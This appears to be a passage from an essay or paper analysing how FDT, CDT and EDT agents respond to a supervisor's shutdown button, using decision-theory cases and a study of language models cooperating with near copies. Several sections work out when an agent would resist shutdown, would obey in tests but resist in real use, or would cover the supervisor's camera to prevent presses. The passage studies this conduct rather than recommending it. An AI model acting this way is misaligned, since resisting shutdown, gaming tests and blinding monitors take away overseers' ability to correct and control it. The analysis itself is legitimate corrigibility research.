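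The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. The player can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT players who see the million take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT player takes only box B. If she would take one box on seeing the million, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If she would take both, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (On seeing box B empty, she takes the $1,000 under either policy.)

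The theories differ here in how they use observations. CDT and EDT players update on seeing that box B is full and stop considering cases in which it is empty. An FDT player uses the observation to select which output to intervene on, in this case her function's output for "both boxes are full". She reasons that if that output were "take both", the predictor would probably have left box B empty, and she would have seen an empty box instead of a full one.

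Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT players would bind themselves to take one box if someone warned them about the problem in advance. An FDT player acts as she would have bound herself to act, so she needs neither the warning nor a way to bind herself. She also never expects to lose by learning more. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT player would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million leads her to take both boxes and the predictor knows this.

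Yudkowsky and Soares prefer choosing a whole policy to choosing a single output, but the two methods differ only in some problems with several agents. Suppose one copy of the warehouse agent wears a red badge and another wears a blue badge, and they must go to different loading bays without talking. If the red copy chooses only its output for "red badge", it has to guess where the blue copy will go. It can avoid guessing by choosing the whole policy "red to bay 1, blue to bay 2", because the blue copy will choose the same policy.

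### A supervisor who screens the agent

Suppose the warehouse supervisor runs the agent only if she predicts that it would obey a press, and her predictions are 99 percent accurate. She wants to press the button on half of all nights. To the agent, a night without a press is worth 100, obeying a press is worth 60, resisting one is worth 100, and not being run is worth 0.

The policy of obeying is worth 0.99 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 79.2, while resisting is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, because the supervisor almost never runs an agent that would resist. An FDT agent therefore obeys, even though it is already running when she presses the button and could get 100 by resisting. The ride to the city corresponds to running the agent, and paying the driver corresponds to obeying.

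A CDT agent resists once she presses the button, because resisting is worth 100 to it and obeying is worth only 60. She foresees this, so she runs it on only one night in a hundred. The agent would bind itself to obey if it could do so before she made her prediction.

An FDT agent obeys if the supervisor's prediction depends on how the agent decides and her accuracy exceeds about 56 percent. If she bases her prediction only on the record of earlier models from the same developer, she runs the agent equally often whatever its policy, so an FDT agent resists.

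Tests can also mislead her. If she bases her prediction on test presses, and the agent can tell a test from a real press, its function receives different inputs in the two cases. It can then obey in tests and resist in the warehouse, which is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. If it cannot tell them apart, it must respond the same way to both, and it obeys.

In that case, a CDT agent may obey too, for the reason Radford Neal gives for simulated players in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it cares about the work the real agent will do, and expects the real agent to obey. If the press is a test, obeying leads the supervisor to run the real agent, which is worth 80. If the press is real, obeying loses 40. The agent obeys if it thinks the chance of a test is more than one third.

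### A supervisor who presses only if she expects obedience

Now suppose the supervisor always runs the agent. If the agent resists a press, the struggle damages the warehouse, so resisting is worth only 30 to the agent. The supervisor also wants to avoid a struggle, so on nights when she would like to stop the agent, she presses the button only if she predicts the agent will obey. Her accuracy and the other values are the same as before.

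If the agent's policy is to obey, she presses the button on 49.5 percent of nights, so the policy is worth 0.505 × 100 + 0.495 × 60 = 80.2. If its policy is to resist, she presses the button only when she wants to and predicts wrongly, which happens on 0.5 percent of nights. That policy is worth 0.995 × 100 + 0.005 × 30 = 99.65, so an FDT agent resists. It resists even on the rare night when she presses the button and obeying would get it 60 rather than 30.

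Better predictions make this supervisor's button less useful. If she predicted no better than chance, obeying would be worth 90 and resisting 82.5, so an FDT agent would obey. It would resist if her accuracy exceeded about 64 percent.

Once the button is pressed, a CDT agent obeys, because obeying is worth 60 to it and resisting is worth 30. But before she makes her prediction, it would gain 19.45 by binding itself to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT agents have a reason to modify themselves before problems of this kind, so a CDT agent obeys here only if it had no chance to bind itself beforehand.

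The next table adds a supervisor who runs every agent and presses the button whenever she wants to, whatever she predicts.

| Supervisor's strategy | Value of resisting a press | Policy of obeying | Policy of resisting | FDT agent | CDT agent after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent only if she predicts obedience | 100 | 79.2 | 1 | Obeys | Resists |
| Ignores her predictions | 100 | 80 | 100 | Resists | Resists |
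| Presses only if she predicts obedience | 30 | 80.2 | 99.65 | Resists | Obeys |
| Ignores her predictions | 30 | 80 | 65 | Obeys | Obeys |

After the button is pressed, an EDT agent acts as a CDT agent would, because it already knows that the supervisor has run it and pressed the button. A change in the supervisor's strategy can change whether the FDT agent obeys, even if the value of resisting stays the same.

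She could get an FDT agent to obey at either value of resisting by screening it first and then pressing the button whenever she wants to. That works only if she is really willing to press when she expects it to resist.

Even then, the agent is not corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense, which requires that it have no reason to prevent the button from being pressed. Suppose the screening supervisor predicts only how the agent responds to presses, and covering her camera would prevent every press. The agent can then raise its value from 79.2 to 99 by covering the camera. It obeys because it would not be run otherwise, so it has a reason to look for ways to gain value that the screening doesn't cover.

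Designs that plan as if someone had set the request for shutdown do better with the hesitant supervisor. Under Carey and Everitt's causal indifference, the normal-work term is 100 whether the agent's policy is to obey or resist, and the shutdown term is higher when the agent obeys. The agent gains nothing by deterring the supervisor from pressing the button, so it obeys whichever decision theory it follows.

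### Blackmail and shutdown requests

The hesitant supervisor is in a similar position to the blackmailer in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. The blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it became public. She can start a program that will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program herself. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts the agent will pay.

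CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. This makes them safe targets. An FDT agent refuses, and a perfect predictor therefore never blackmails it. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of agents that would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses. It pays if the error rate is above 0.1 percent. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as a rate at which it pays, evidently a slip for 0.11.)

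Schwarz considers refusing to pay insane. In his version, the agent can avoid ruin by paying $1 and is certain that it will never face a similar choice again. The blackmail has already happened, so the agent cannot choose to avoid it. He also says that agents that pay do far better among those that have received the demand, and that FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how rarely they receive one.

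He adds that a CDT agent can deter blackmail if it has enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer to giving in. Adjusting an agent's values can also produce obedience. If the screening supervisor's CDT agent valued resisting at 50 instead of 100, it would obey after a press, and she would run it on 99 percent of nights. This seems a better way for a designer to get obedience than using FDT, because the agent would obey regardless of what the supervisor predicted.

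Whether a shutdown request counts as a threat depends on what the supervisor would do if she expected resistance. The hesitant supervisor is like the blackmailer in that each would leave the agent alone if she expected it to refuse, and the agent would be better off. A supervisor who presses the button regardless isn't making a threat in this sense, since a policy of resisting doesn't deter her. The screening supervisor is more like the driver in the desert, because the agent is better off accepting her terms than if she had never offered them.

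This distinction does not depend on whether the supervisor is right to stop the agent. Suppose she wants to press the button because parcels are blocking a fire exit, while a thief wants to press it to rob the warehouse. If both would hold back when they expected resistance, an FDT agent with the values above has the same reason to resist them both. It would treat them differently only if its utility function gave weight to the fire exit or to the supervisor's authority.

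### Following a policy after it has lost

The hesitant supervisor occasionally predicts wrongly and presses the button on an FDT agent that resists. The agent then knows that its policy has failed to deter her, but it still resists and gets 30 when it could have 60. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* attacks this kind of behaviour with a more extreme case, called Bomb.

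An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted it would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

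An FDT agent takes Left, on MacAskill's reading, while CDT and EDT agents take Right. The FDT agent nearly always finds Left empty and saves $100, and it burns only if the predictor errs. Given these odds, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb and knows what will happen if it takes either box. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of every option's outcome should choose the option with the best outcome.

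The reading depends on what the simulated agent saw, which the case doesn't specify. If the predictor showed it an empty Left box, it was responding to a different observation from the real agent's. The real agent can then take Right on seeing a bomb without changing what it imagines the predictor predicted. MacAskill's conclusion requires that the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note.

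Defenders of FDT reply that the situation almost never arises for an agent that would take Left. They compare MacAskill to someone who criticises a good bet because it lost. The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler cannot take back a lost bet, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Their better argument is that an agent cannot get the benefit of a policy if it would drop the policy whenever following it turned out badly, because an accurate predictor would foresee that. This is a good reason to build an agent that follows the policy, but a weaker reason for an agent already facing the bomb to take Left and burn, since the policy can no longer benefit it.

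Guaranteed Payoffs wouldn't solve the supervisors' problem either. After a supervisor presses the button, the agent knows what obeying and resisting are worth. An agent that follows the principle will obey the hesitant supervisor, for 60 instead of 30, and resist the screening supervisor, for 100 instead of 60. Dropping a policy once it gives the lower payoff makes the agent obey the hesitant supervisor, but it also removes the agent's reason to keep its side of the bargain with the screening supervisor.

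### How language models treat near copies

Some language models already change their choices when they learn that another player resembles them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was. The scores ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and each model made each decision ten times.

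With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six models always defected at a similarity score of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of trials at a score of 80 percent but never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two choices throughout.

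In their written reasoning, some models, such as GPT 5.4 mini, treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice they couldn't affect, as a CDT player does. Others took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to calculate expected values. Kundu and colleagues had another model search the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It found that the players mostly cited their own gain and rarely the welfare of both players, so the cooperation doesn't seem to come from generosity.

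Some of the effect may come from the mere mention of similarity. Three of the models cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise.

These results are weak evidence about whether a model would obey a supervisor who predicts it, because EDT and FDT players both cooperate with a close copy but act differently once the screening supervisor has pressed the button. The EDT agent then resists her, and the FDT agent obeys. Asking a model about the ordinary Newcomb problem doesn't separate the two theories either, since both recommend taking one box. DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of 537 questions on Newcomb-like problems, includes that question among 130 about models' attitudes. To test whether a model would keep to a policy of obeying, an experimenter would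 have to show it that the supervisor had already run it and pressed the button, and then ask for its choice.
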